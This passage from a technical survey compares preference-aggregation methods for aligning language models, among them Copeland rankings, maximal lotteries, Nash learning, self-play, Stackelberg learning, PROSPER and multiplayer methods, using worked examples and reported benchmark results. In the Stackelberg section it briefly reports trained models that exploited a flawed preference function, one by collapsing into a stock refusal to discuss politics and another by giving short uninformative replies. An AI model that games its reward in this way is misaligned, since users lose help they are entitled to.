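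Their remedy, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, uses both kinds of information. (Pareto optimality is another name for unanimity.) It builds a ranking from the top:

1. Consider only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference.
2. Give first place to the response with the highest Copeland score among those that can come first in such a ranking.
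3. Keep that choice fixed, fill second place in the same way, and continue down the list.

In the four-response example, this gives the order J, K, L′, L. The method satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency, and it puts a response first if a majority of annotators rank it first. If an annotator moves the winning response up in their ranking, it still wins. The method requires solving a number of small optimisation problems that grows with the square of the number of responses. Annotators don't have to rank every response, but developers need to know which preferences are unanimous and which response the majority prefers in each pair. Ge and colleagues present the method as a theoretical contribution and do not claim that it outperforms RLHF.

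The guarantee assumes that the features can express every annotator's ranking. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that assumption. They add a separate adjustment to each response's linear reward and look for the smallest total adjustment that satisfies every unanimous preference and, where possible, every majority preference. They also note that Ge and colleagues' main proof contains a wrong parameter value, which is easy to correct.

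If the majorities form cycles, enough of them are removed to break the cycles, but unanimous preferences are always kept. A Condorcet winner keeps all its wins, because a response that never loses cannot be part of a cycle. In Example 2, removing any one of the three majorities breaks the cycle, and the choice determines the winner. For instance, X comes first if Z's win over X is removed.

The adjustments apply only to responses in the data, so a deployed model has to score new responses with the linear part alone. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore propose a second version that also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On a dataset of real preferences with labels from individual annotators, this version produced only 16% fewer violations of unanimous and majority preferences than a linear Bradley–Terry model.

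Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss and change the comparisons. The difference in features between two responses has a direction and a length. They prove that a linear model satisfies unanimity if the directions are spread evenly and all the lengths are equal, provided at least two annotators want different things. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but spreading the directions evenly may require new data or different weights on existing pairs. Developers would then be choosing the pool of responses and how to pair them in order to satisfy unanimity.

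Pairwise majority consistency can still fail under this design, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is always desirable. If 51% of annotators want one set of weights and 49% want another, the criterion requires the model to adopt the first set entirely, and to switch to the second as soon as the majority reverses. They suggest that a compromise would be better in many applications.

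## Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

In a Condorcet cycle, Borda and Copeland scores both depend on the pool of opponents. A maximal lottery does not, because it is a policy that scores at least 0.5 on average against every possible opponent. In Example 2, a mixture of the three responses can do this, but no single response can, since each loses to another by majority.

### The margin game

The margin of one response over another is the share of annotators who prefer it minus the share who prefer the other:

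M(y, y′) = P(y ≻ y′) − P(y′ ≻ y) = 2 · P(y ≻ y′) − 1

**Example 2: margins**

| | against X | against Y | against Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Y | −0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Z | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 |

This margin matrix defines a zero-sum game. Two players each choose a policy without seeing the other's, and each policy produces a response. The first player gains the margin between the two responses, and the second loses the same amount. The first player's average gain is 2 · P(π ≻ π′) − 1, so a maximal lottery is a policy that never loses on average. Checking the policy against each single response is enough, because its average gain against a mixed policy is a weighted average of its gains against single responses.

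With finitely many responses, such a policy always exists. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite zero-sum game has a value v, meaning that the first player has a policy that gains at least v on average and the second has one that limits the first player's average gain to v. In the margin game, a player who copies the other's policy breaks even on average. Neither player can therefore guarantee a positive average gain, so v is zero, and a policy that guarantees an average gain of at least zero is a maximal lottery.

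In Example 2, let x, y and z be the probabilities that the lottery gives to X, Y and Z. Its average margins are

- against X: −0.4y + 0.1z
- against Y: 0.4x − 0.2z
- against Z: −0.1x + 0.2y

If none of these is negative, then z ≥ 4y ≥ 2x ≥ z. All three inequalities must therefore be equalities, so the only maximal lottery is (2/7, 1/7, 4/7). Every response scores 0.5 against it. For example, X scores (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.45) / 7 = 0.5.

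The lottery gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Z gets the highest probability because X beats Y by the widest margin, and Z is the only response that beats X. Only five of the twenty annotators rank Z first, so the lottery does not assign probability in proportion to first-place rankings. Against a uniform pool, X would be the Borda winner, with a score of 0.55.

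In Example 1, the lottery puts all its probability on B. Any policy that sometimes answers R or G scores less than 0.5 against B.

### Four names for one idea

The mathematician Germain Kreweras described maximal lotteries in a paper published in 1965, and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn developed the theory in 1984. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) applies the idea to language models and also cites work by Simpson and Kramer on the minimax winner, another name for a maximal lottery.

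In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) reached the same concept from machine learning and called it the von Neumann winner. They studied systems that learn from comparisons, such as a search engine that mixes two rankings of results and observes which ones users click. Most earlier work had assumed that a Condorcet winner exists, but they dropped that assumption by letting the system choose at random. They also noted that adding identical copies of an option can change the Borda or Copeland winner but does not affect the von Neumann winner, so in Example 2, copies of X would share its 2/7.

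The fourth name, Nash equilibrium, comes from game theory, where it means a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the equilibrium policy of Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) is a maximal lottery. The key step is the identity above, which shows that win rates and margins differ only by a factor of two and a constant, so the same policy is optimal for both. The result still holds with ties if undecided annotators pick either response with equal probability.

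### Which responses the lottery uses

Liu and colleagues prove that, if no pair is tied, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. More generally, every response with positive probability belongs to the Smith set, which they call the Condorcet winning set.

To see why, suppose a lottery gives some probability to responses outside the set. A second policy could choose only from the set, keeping the lottery's relative probabilities there. When the lottery produces a response from the set, the second policy scores 0.5 on average. When the lottery produces a response outside the set, the second policy scores more than 0.5, because every member of the set beats every response outside it. The lottery therefore loses to the second policy and cannot be maximal. If the lottery gives the set no probability, any member of the set beats it.

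The maximal lottery uses all three responses in a cycle of three, but may leave some out of a cycle of four or more. In the earlier example with rankings D, E, F, H; E, F, H, D; and F, H, D, E, the Smith set contained H even though everyone preferred F to H. The maximal lottery gives D, E and F a probability of one third each and gives H zero probability.

Liu and colleagues present mixed equilibria as a way to preserve minority preferences, but this works only when there is no Condorcet winner. In Example 1, the two annotators who rank B last get B every time.

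Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) argue in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the equilibrium is also less sensitive than RLHF to small changes in the population. In their example of a three-way cycle, making one type of annotator slightly rarer shifts the lottery's probabilities slightly, while the top-scoring response can change abruptly. But the lottery's probabilities do change abruptly when a cycle breaks. If two of the five annotators who rank Z, X, Y in Example 2 swapped their first two choices, X would beat Z by 11 to 9 and its probability would rise from 2/7 to 1, while its Borda score against a uniform pool would rise only from 0.55 to 0.58.

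### Learning preferences without rewards

NLHF starts by fitting a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates P(y ≻ y′). It can represent cyclic preferences, which a reward model cannot. With unlimited data and an unrestricted model, its estimate for a pair does not depend on how often that pair appears in the data, unlike the rewards fitted to Example 1.

Munos and colleagues found that a preference model was slightly more accurate than a reward model. They trained both kinds of model on 92,820 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. On held-out comparisons, the preference model agreed with people about 78% of the time at its best, and a reward model of the same size agreed about 76% of the time.

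The second stage trains a policy to reach the equilibrium. In Example 2, training each new policy to beat the previous one does not work, because the best replies cycle from X to Z to Y and back to X. Fictitious play, a method from 1951, instead finds the best reply to an equal mixture of all earlier policies. The table shows its steps in Example 2, starting with X and keeping the current response when there is a tie.

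| Policies so far | Shares of X, Y, Z among them | Highest win rate against their mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.17, 0.33, 0.50 | 0.542 |
| 43 | 0.23, 0.21, 0.56 | 0.514 |
| 219 | 0.26, 0.16, 0.57 | 0.504 |

The mixture approaches the lottery, but the latest policy is always a single response that loses to another. The method also cycles more slowly over time, and by the end it chooses Z 56 times in a row. For a language model, playing against the mixture requires storing many old versions of the model and generating text from them.

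### Self-play and averaging

Self-play preference optimisation (SPO), the method that *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduced, uses the current policy as its own opponent and changes it gradually. For a language model, a training step works as follows:

1. Draw several responses to the same prompt from the current policy.
2. Compare them in pairs, and reward each response with its win rate against the others.
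3. Make responses with high win rates more likely, then draw new responses from the updated policy.

In the idealised version, each update multiplies the probability of response y by exp(s · P(y ≻ π_t)) and rescales, where π_t is the current policy and s is the step size. Standard methods for solving such games train two policies against each other. Swamy and colleagues show that one policy is enough, because two policies that start out identical face the same opponent and make the same updates.

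The average of all the policies converges to a maximal lottery. The proof uses the no-regret property, which means that over many rounds the learner's average score comes as close as desired to that of the best single response in hindsight. A policy always scores 0.5 against itself, so no single response can average much more than 0.5 against the sequence of policies. That average is also the response's win rate against an equal mixture of the policies.

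The latest policy need not converge. In Example 2, an update changes KL(π* ‖ π_t), the divergence of the current policy from the lottery π*, by

log(Σ π_t(y) · exp(s · P(y ≻ π_t))) − s · P(π* ≻ π_t)

The second term is s/2, because the lottery scores 0.5 against everything. The first term is at least s/2, because the policy scores 0.5 against itself and the average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average. The divergence therefore never shrinks, and the policy circles the lottery while drifting outwards.

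Swamy and colleagues observed such circling in a simulated four-legged robot. They defined preferences so that each final position lost to positions slightly further round a circle. During training, the robot's final position repeatedly swept round the full circle. Its average behaviour was roughly what the symmetry of the game requires, but at any one time it favoured one direction. In a simpler test with three options and three groups of annotators, SPO came very close to the exact lottery across a range of group sizes, while a method that kept refitting a reward model usually ended up choosing a single option.

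The convergence guarantee applies to the mixture of policies, but the practical version of SPO returns the single policy that does best on validation data. When preferences form a cycle, this can be a policy that another response beats easily.

### The regularised equilibrium

A KL penalty can make the latest policy converge too. Munos and colleagues apply it to both players, so that the first player's score becomes

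P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

This game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy π*. Since π* is the best penalised reply to itself, the formula for training against a fixed opponent applies with μ = π*:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. Vojnović writes the equilibrium in this form. The policy appears on both sides, so finding it usually takes repeated calculation. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, an idea from economics in which players choose better options more often but not always.

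Solving the equation for Example 2 with a uniform reference policy gives:

| Penalty strength τ | Equilibrium (X, Y, Z) | Highest win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35, 0.32, 0.33 | 0.548 |
| 0.1 | 0.44, 0.21, 0.35 | 0.523 |
| 0.01 | 0.33, 0.13, 0.54 | 0.504 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.29, 0.14, 0.57 | 0.500 |

At τ = 0.1 the most likely response is X, the Borda winner against a uniform pool, not Z. A strong penalty keeps π* close to π_ref, so a response's win rate against π* is close to its Borda score against π_ref. A developer who uses NLHF with a strong penalty is therefore still largely training against the starting model. If that model writes X 80% of the time and the others 10% each, the equilibrium probabilities at τ = 0.1 are 0.82, 0.02 and 0.16.

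Nash-MD, the main algorithm of Munos and colleagues, finds this equilibrium by training the current policy against a blend of itself and the reference policy. The blend gives each response a probability proportional to π(y)^(1−β) · π_ref(y)^β, where β lies between 0 and 1. In the language-model version, each step draws one response from the current policy and one from the blend, gets a preference probability from the preference model, and updates the policy using that probability and the KL penalty. This version only approximates the blend, because it combines the two models' scores one token at a time.

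In the idealised version, each update with step size s multiplies the divergence from the equilibrium by 1 − sτ, then adds an error of at most 2s². If the steps get smaller at the right rate, the divergence after T updates is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). The guarantee is therefore weakest for the small values of the penalty τ that bring the equilibrium close to a maximal lottery. Guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 takes about 80,000 updates at τ = 0.1 and 8 million at τ = 0.01, though actual convergence may be faster.

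Another version, Nash-EMA, averages the parameters of past models and uses the result as the opponent. This saves storage, but a model with averaged parameters does not in general produce the average of the models' responses.

Munos and colleagues compared several opponents on the summarisation task, with a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, as the final judge.

| Opponent during training | Win rate against starting model | Win rate against self-play model |
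|---|---|---|
| Current policy (self-play, β = 0) | 0.983 | 0.500 |
| Blend, β = 0.125 | 0.982 | 0.592 |
| Blend, β = 0.75 | 0.965 | 0.310 |
| Starting model (β = 1) | 0.943 | 0.211 |

An RLHF model scored 0.990 and 0.511. Munos and colleagues caution that RLHF used a different kind of learned model and that they did not tune each method separately, so the test does not establish which method is better.

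The last row is surprising because the policy trained specifically to beat the starting model had the lowest win rate against it of all the trained policies. If training had fully maximised that win rate, and the judge's preferences had matched the preference model's, no other policy could have done better. The result must therefore come from the penalty, incomplete training or differences between the judge and the preference model, any of which could also affect the other rows.

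### The colour experiments

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested RLHF and SPO on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, by asking it for its favourite colour. For each population, they generated 2,048 comparisons by repeatedly drawing two colours and one annotator at random. RLHF used a reward model fitted to these comparisons, while SPO used the dataset's preference shares directly.

| Population | RLHF result | SPO result |
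|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R, nearly always | B, nearly always |
| Example 1 without G | B, nearly always | B, nearly always |
| Ana, Bob and Carla's cycle | G, always | Each colour about a third of the time |

The first two rows match the theory. Adding G makes R the Borda winner but leaves the maximal lottery on B. In the third population all three colours have equal Borda scores, so RLHF's choice of G was arbitrary.

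The cyclic test is weaker evidence for SPO than it looks. The researchers added a bonus for varied output to SPO training, made 10% of each batch a uniform sample of the three colours, and returned a mixture of the policies from all training rounds. All three choices push the result towards equal shares, which happened to be the correct answer. Testing on a population like Example 2, where the maximal lottery is 29, 14 and 57 per cent, would show whether SPO finds the maximal lottery or only produces varied output. The Example 1 result is more convincing, because SPO settled on B despite the pressure towards variety.

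The experiment also did not need a trained preference model, because SPO could look up the preference for every pair. It therefore shows that a language model can learn an equilibrium over three known options, but not how well this works when a preference model must predict preferences between responses that no annotator has compared.

### Does this remove the baseline?

Unlike reward fitting, solving the game doesn't require developers to choose each response's share of the pool. Duplicating R or G in Example 1 no longer matters, nor does adding or removing a response outside the Smith set. But developers still choose which responses are allowed, and when preferences form a cycle, that choice can decide the outcome.

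| Responses allowed in Example 2 | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|
| X, Y and Z | 2/7, 1/7, 4/7 |
| X and Y | X |
| Y and Z | Y |
| X and Z | Z |

Dudík and colleagues explicitly define the von Neumann winner relative to a chosen set of policies, such as all decision trees of a certain kind. The reference policy π_ref has a similar role in NLHF, because the equilibrium gives no probability to a response that has zero probability under π_ref. A length limit or content filter also excludes possible opponents.

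Even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct, limits on how a policy can mix responses can make the policy with the highest average reward lose to another policy more than half the time. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose rewards are 0, log 9 and log 2. Without restrictions, always giving the second response is best by both average reward and win rate. If a policy must give the first response exactly twice the probability of the second, the highest average reward comes from giving the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. But always giving the third response also satisfies the restriction, and it beats that mixture with probability 50/99.

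The training data still matter. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that a real preference model's estimates depend on how much data it has for each kind of response. If the game leads the policy towards responses that were rare in the comparisons, the equilibrium may reflect the preference model's errors more than people's preferences.

Choosing to prepare for the worst opponent can lower the win rate against other opponents. In Example 2, the lottery scores exactly 0.5 against every mixture of X, Y and Z, while always answering X would score 0.55 against a uniform mixture. A developer who knows which alternatives users will see may reasonably prefer the higher win rate to protection against opponents that never appear.

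### The objection to random answers

Under a maximal lottery, two people who ask the same question can get different answers by chance. In Example 2, this randomness is measurably worse than always giving the same answer.

| Policy | Annotators who get their first choice | Annotators who get their last choice | Largest share who prefer some other response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | 45% | 30% | 55% |
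| Always Y | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Always Z | 25% | 30% | 60% |
| Maximal lottery | 31% | 31% | 50% |

The figures for the lottery are averages over its random choice. Compared with always answering X, the lottery gives fewer people their first choice and slightly more people their last. In return, the strongest alternative wins only 50% of comparisons against the lottery, instead of 55% against X. This protection also holds only on average, because once the lottery has produced an answer, a majority still prefers some other response.

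One reply is Swamy and colleagues' argument that randomising avoids leaving a large group consistently unhappy. They illustrate this with a population split evenly between two options, where a tiny error in a reward model can lead a policy to choose one option almost exclusively. However, when the split is exactly even, every policy is a maximal lottery, including one that always picks the same option. If the split is slightly uneven, the maximal lottery always picks the majority's choice. Giving each group its way in proportion to its size requires a different rule, such as drawing one annotator at random and using that person's first choice. In Example 2, this rule would pick X 45% of the time, Y 30% and Z 25%.

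Language models already vary their answers because they normally draw each token at random. For many prompts this variation is harmless. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give the example of a summary of the French Revolution, for which many different texts may be good enough to belong to the Smith set. Variation is harder to defend when the answers differ in substance, for instance if a model helps one person with a borderline request but refuses the same request from another. A developer could make the random choice once per user to keep each person's answers consistent, but different users could still get different answers.

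Removing the randomness after training does not solve the problem either. A model that learned the lottery in Example 2 but always gave its most likely response would always answer Z, even though 60% of annotators prefer Y to Z. A developer who wants a fixed answer would do better to choose the response whose worst pairwise defeat is by the smallest margin, which here is X.

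## Methods that restrict or enlarge the set of opponents

A maximal lottery is not beaten on average by any opponent that must choose its response without seeing the lottery's. Three recent methods change the opponent. Stackelberg learning lets the opponent see the response before choosing its own. PROSPER lets the opponent choose the criterion of judgment but keeps it near the reference policy. Multiplayer Nash preference optimisation replaces the single opponent with a population of opponents.

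### An opponent that answers second

In a Stackelberg game, a model from economics, a leader commits to a move and a follower replies after seeing it. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, train two policies this way. The leader π writes a response y, and the follower ω reads the prompt and y before writing its own response y′. The leader maximises, and the follower minimises, the average of

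P(y ≻ y′) − τ_L · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ_F · KL(ω ‖ ω_ref)

The leader and the follower each have their own reference policy and penalty strength. Once the leader has given an answer y, the follower faces the fixed-opponent problem with y as the opponent, so its optimal policy is proportional to ω_ref(y′) · exp(P(y′ ≻ y)/τ_F). The follower learns to improve on a given answer, and the leader learns to write answers that are hard to improve on.

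Without penalties, the follower in Example 2 gives the best reply to each answer: Z to X, X to Y and Y to Z. The leader would win 45 per cent of comparisons with X, 30 per cent with Y and 40 per cent with Z, so it always answers X. The maximal lottery would win only 40 per cent against this follower, because randomising doesn't help when the follower sees the chosen answer before replying.

When KL penalties are applied, the original work's formula for the leader's policy omits the follower's penalty, even though that penalty varies with y. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) derive a general solution that includes it. In Example 2, with uniform reference policies and both penalty coefficients set to 0.1, the corrected formula gives X, Y and Z probabilities of 0.51, 0.16 and 0.33, compared with 0.52, 0.12 and 0.36 under the original formula, so the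 omission has little effect in this example.

Pásztor and colleagues value the follower mainly because it provides second attempts. A user who rejects X gets Z, and one who rejects Z gets Y. The table shows how many of Example 2's annotators have seen their first choice after each attempt.

| Attempts | Leader, then follower | Independent draws from the maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 31% |
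| 2 | 70% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 63% |

This works only because the population's preferences form a cycle. In Example 1, the leader answers B and the best reply to B is also B, so the two annotators who want R never see it, however often they ask. The follower's reply is based on the population's preferences and uses no information about the person who rejected the answer.

In practice, one language model plays both leader and follower. It answers the prompt, then receives that answer with an instruction to improve it, and a preference model compares the two answers. In the main runs, the follower's loss had five times the weight of the leader's so that the follower adapted faster. The original convergence guarantee covers only the average of the policies over training. Formenti and colleagues prove that the latest policies of a related algorithm also converge if both penalties are positive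 and the sets of prompts and responses are finite.

Methods called "Stackelberg" can have different opponents. Formenti and colleagues use the same order of play to find weak spots in preference models. Their follower looks for a response that makes several preference models disagree, and their leader tries to prevent the disagreement. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes another method, in which the language model leads and the reward model follows.

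### How well the follower does

Pásztor and colleagues built their preference function from HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings on five attributes. Each attribute counts as one vote, with the verbosity vote going to the shorter response and the complexity vote to the simpler one. With twenty responses per prompt, these votes produced at least one cycle for 57% of prompts. They then trained small Qwen 2.5 models and compared them with models trained by Nash-MD, the algorithm for the simultaneous game.

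| Size of starting model | Leader's win rate against Nash-MD | Follower's win rate against Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.503 | 0.594 |
| 1.5B | 0.377 | 0.511 |
| 3B | 0.362 | 0.493 |

The follower's advantage at the smallest size seems to come from its training. When the Nash-MD model received the same instruction to improve its answers, its second attempts won only 49% of comparisons with its first. But at the larger sizes, the leader lost clearly and the follower needed two attempts to match its opponent. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that more training or a smaller weight on the follower would help the leader.

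The preference function also rewarded some poor behaviour, so high win rates on it are weak evidence of good answers. The ordinary RLHF model in the 0.5B comparison collapsed into a stock refusal to discuss politics, which scored well on brevity and simplicity. One 1.5B Stackelberg model, trained with equal weights on the two roles, won 85% of comparisons with its starting model by giving short, uninformative replies that asked for more details.

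A larger test used an 8B Tülu 3 model and a different judge. The length-adjusted scores on AlpacaEval 2 were 44.6 for the follower, 35.0 for the leader, and 33.4 for a DPO model trained from the same starting point. But the follower scored lower than the leader on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions, with 61.9 against 71.7.

### An adversary that also picks the criterion

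The researchers combined HelpSteer2's five attributes into one preference probability by averaging the votes, whereas *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2021) keeps the criteria separate. One policy may not be a maximal lottery on every criterion at once, so the paper proposes the Blackwell winner, the policy that does best when an adversary chooses both the opponent and the criterion. With a single criterion, the Blackwell winner is the maximal lottery.

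With several criteria, the adversary can become too strong. The three answers from the first section rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on accuracy; C, A, B on clarity; and B, C, A on brevity. If we add a nonsense answer D that loses to all three on every criterion, a policy that always answers A scores 0, the same as one that always answers D, because every answer has an opponent that always beats it on some criterion. Even the best policy, an equal mixture of A, B and C, scores only 1/6, because on accuracy the adversary replies with A, which ties with itself and beats B and C.

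With several criteria, the order of play also matters. If the opponent had to commit first, the policy could copy it and score 0.5 on every criterion. In a game with one criterion, the policy can guarantee 0.5 whether it moves first or second, and self-play relies on this.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, restrain the adversary by penalising the opponent for leaving the reference policy. Write P_k for the preference probability on criterion k and τ_opp for the strength of this penalty. The maximum-entropy Blackwell winner is the policy π that maximises

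V(π) = the minimum, over k and π′, of P_k(π ≻ π′) + τ_opp · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

The original version lets the adversary spread weight over the criteria, but the most damaging choice always puts all the weight on one criterion. An opponent that always gives an answer the reference model writes once in a million times incurs a penalty of 13.8 · τ_opp. At τ_opp = 0.1 the penalty is 1.38, which is larger than any possible gain in preference probability.

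With a uniform reference policy, the penalty separates the good answer from the nonsense:

| Policy | Value without a penalty | Value at τ_opp = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0.30 |
| Equal mixture of A, B and C | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Always D | 0 | 0.10 |

The right-hand column includes the opponent's KL cost, so its numbers are not win rates.

### From a fixed opponent to a maximal lottery

The penalty also gives the opponent a formula. It chooses y′ with probability proportional to π_ref(y′) · exp(−P_k(π ≻ y′)/τ_opp), which favours responses that do well against the current policy. Substituting this into V leaves one policy to train:

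V(π) = the minimum over k of −τ_opp · log Σ π_ref(y′) · exp(−P_k(π ≻ y′)/τ_opp)

Example 2 has one criterion, so it isolates the effect of restricting the opponent. With a uniform reference policy, the optimum is:

| Opponent's penalty τ_opp | Optimal policy (X, Y, Z) |
|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 0.29, 0.14, 0.57 |
| 0.01 | 0.33, 0.12, 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.66, 0, 0.34 |
| Above about 0.21 | 1, 0, 0 |

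When the opponent can be any policy, training produces the maximal lottery. Holding the opponent tightly to the reference policy amounts to training against that fixed policy, so the result again depends on the starting model.

PROSPER, the training algorithm, works through each prompt as follows:

1. Sample responses from the current policy and the reference policy, and have a judge compare them on each criterion.
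2. Pick the criterion with the lowest estimated V.
3. Score new responses by their win rate on that criterion against the reference responses, giving more weight to those that do well against the current policy.
4. Fit the policy's changes in log-probability to the differences between these scores.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models on prompts with checklists written by a language model, and treated each item as a criterion. Two simplified versions show what each of the adversary's choices adds. RLCF, an earlier checklist method, has no opponent and takes a weighted average of item scores. The results are for 7B models.

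| Training method | Criterion | Opponent | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSPER | Worst item | Near the reference | 49.2 | 55.4 | 37.6 |
| One overall judgment | Whole checklist | Near the reference | 44.2 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| Fixed opponent | Worst item | The reference | 47.6 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| RLCF | Weighted average | None | 42.5 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
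| No further training | | | 42.4 | 37.1 | 25.3 |

Letting the opponent move away from the reference added between 1.6 and 4.2 points. For 3B models, it added about one point on each measure, which could easily be chance. The test was mild because each estimate used only two reference responses, so the opponent could only shift weight between them. The researchers also used Arena-Hard results to decide what share of the training pairs to keep, so that benchmark is not a fully independent check.

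### A population of opponents

According to *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), training against a single opponent can make a policy oscillate and overfit. In their method, MNPO, each of n policies maximises its average win rate against the other n − 1, with the usual KL penalty. In the idealised algorithm, a policy's next version gives each response a probability proportional to the geometric mean of the other policies' probabilities for that response, multiplied by exp(s · w), where s is the step size and w is the response's average win rate against those policies.

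If all players share the same preferences, the larger population does not change the target. When every other player uses the maximal lottery, no response can have an average win rate above 0.5 against them, so the lottery is still an equilibrium. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, make this point and conclude that the multiplayer game has no theoretical advantage over the two-player game.

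When the opponents are not at equilibrium, the best response can depend on how they are weighted. Wu and colleagues take their opponents from earlier rounds of training and give each a weight, which they chose by trying 0, 0.1, 0.333, 0.5, 0.667 and 0.9. Suppose that in Example 2 one earlier policy always answered X and a later one always answered Z. The best response is Z if the later policy has less than 5/7 of the weight, and Y if it has more. Raising the later policy's weight from 0.667 to 0.9 would therefore change the best response from Z to Y.

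The practical loss gives the earlier policies a different role from the one their name suggests. The current policy writes both responses in every training pair. For each pair, the loss compares log(π(chosen)/π(rejected)) with a weighted sum of the same log-ratio under the earlier policies, plus a target gap. By the argument used for IPO, with a constant target gap the best fit is proportional to

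(product of earlier policies, each raised to its weight) · exp(c · P(y ≻ π_t))

where π_t is the current policy and c depends on the target gap. The only opponent in the win rate is π_t. The earlier policies are anchors, which hold the new policy near them. Wu and colleagues prove something similar for a proposed version that uses outside models as "opponents": it amounts to maximising reward while staying close to each of those models, as in training a student on several teachers.

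Their experiments ran three rounds of training on Gemma 2 9B. The table gives length-adjusted scores on AlpacaEval 2.

| Number of players | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 53.3 | 54.3 | 57.3 | 57.4 |

INPO, an earlier method, scored 56.1. Wu and colleagues classify it as a three-player method because its loss contains both the current and the reference policy. The gain of about one point over INPO therefore comes from which policies enter the loss and how they are weighted. The gain was larger on Arena-Hard, 52.3 against 48.0. The experiments did not test the method on cyclic preferences, because a reward model supplied the labels.

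In another version, three players each learn from a different reward model. Their policies scored 57.6, 56.0 and 59.6 on AlpacaEval 2, each 1.8 to 3.9 points above the average for the matching two-player runs. The convergence proof no longer applies because the players have different objectives.

### When the user sees several answers

Cai and Zheng change the scoring, which changes the policy that training treats as optimal. In their game, each of k + 1 players gives one response, and a player wins if the user prefers its response to all k others. If a policy from the symmetric equilibrium writes k responses and the user picks the best, the policy wins at least k/(k + 1) of comparisons with any single response, which is the most any method can guarantee in general.

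In Example 1 with k = 2, the equilibrium policy returns R 20% of the time and B 80%, assuming annotators are equally likely to pick any of several identical responses. Two draws from this policy win exactly two thirds of comparisons with either R or B. The maximal lottery always returns B, so two draws from it beat R only 60% of the time. The two annotators who want R see it in 36% of pairs drawn from the equilibrium policy, even though B is the Condorcet winner.

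### Which opponents are legitimate

Stackelberg learning explicitly assumes that a good answer should hold up against a rival written after seeing it. The designer must still choose whose preferences the follower is trained to satisfy and how far the follower may move from its reference policy. The method is better suited to products where users ask for revisions than to those where they see a single reply.

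PROSPER states that opponents should resemble what the reference model would write, and that a policy should be judged by its worst criterion. The designer still supplies the reference model, the penalty and the list of criteria. Adding a criterion can lower a policy's value but never raise it, and one badly written criterion can dominate training on its prompt.

The premise of MNPO is that a policy should do well against a population of opponents rather than a single one. In its main version, those opponents are past versions of the model. The theory does not specify how many to include or how to weight them. Wu and colleagues chose the weights by grid search, which can find weights that train well but does not establish which opponents should count.

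## How much the baseline changes results in measured data

Many scores in the earlier sections come from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. In both benchmarks, an AI judge compares each model's answers with those of one anchor model, and a model's score is its win rate against that anchor. Using an anchor saves money, because ranking 22 models takes 21 sets of comparisons instead of the 231 needed to compare every pair. But the leaderboard then shows a single column of a preference table, with models in place of responses. In Example 1, the top response depends on the column, with R first in the column for G and B first in the column for R.

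### Twenty anchors on AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts and normally uses a version of GPT-4 Turbo as the anchor. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how much that choice matters. They had GPT-4 Turbo judge every pair of 20 models, then used each model in turn as the anchor to produce 20 rankings. Only four of the 20 models held the same rank in every ranking. On average, 61% of models kept their rank between any two rankings.

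Exact rank is a strict measure because when one model moves from fifth place to first, four others each drop a place, even though their order among themselves stays the same.

The rankings changed even though the overall win rates contained no cycle. GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 0.50 against GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus. Under the Bradley–Terry model, GPT-4 Turbo should also have a win rate of 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus, but it had 0.72. Small departures from the model's predictions are enough to reorder closely matched models.

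AI judges often favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Xu and colleagues therefore showed the judge each pair twice in each order and averaged the four results. When they instead kept one of the four at random, a cycle appeared in which Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi 34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5 72B. Averaging all four removed the cycle, so it is poor evidence of a stable circular preference.

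### Cycles on single prompts

An average over 805 prompts can hide cycles on individual prompts. To look for these cycles, Xu and colleagues chose four sets of three models and counted the prompts on which the judge's preferences were inconsistent, using a broader and a narrower definition. The broader count treats a preference probability between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie, so it also includes inconsistencies that come from near-even preferences, like those Brocai and Becker found. The narrower count has no ties and includes only strict cycles.

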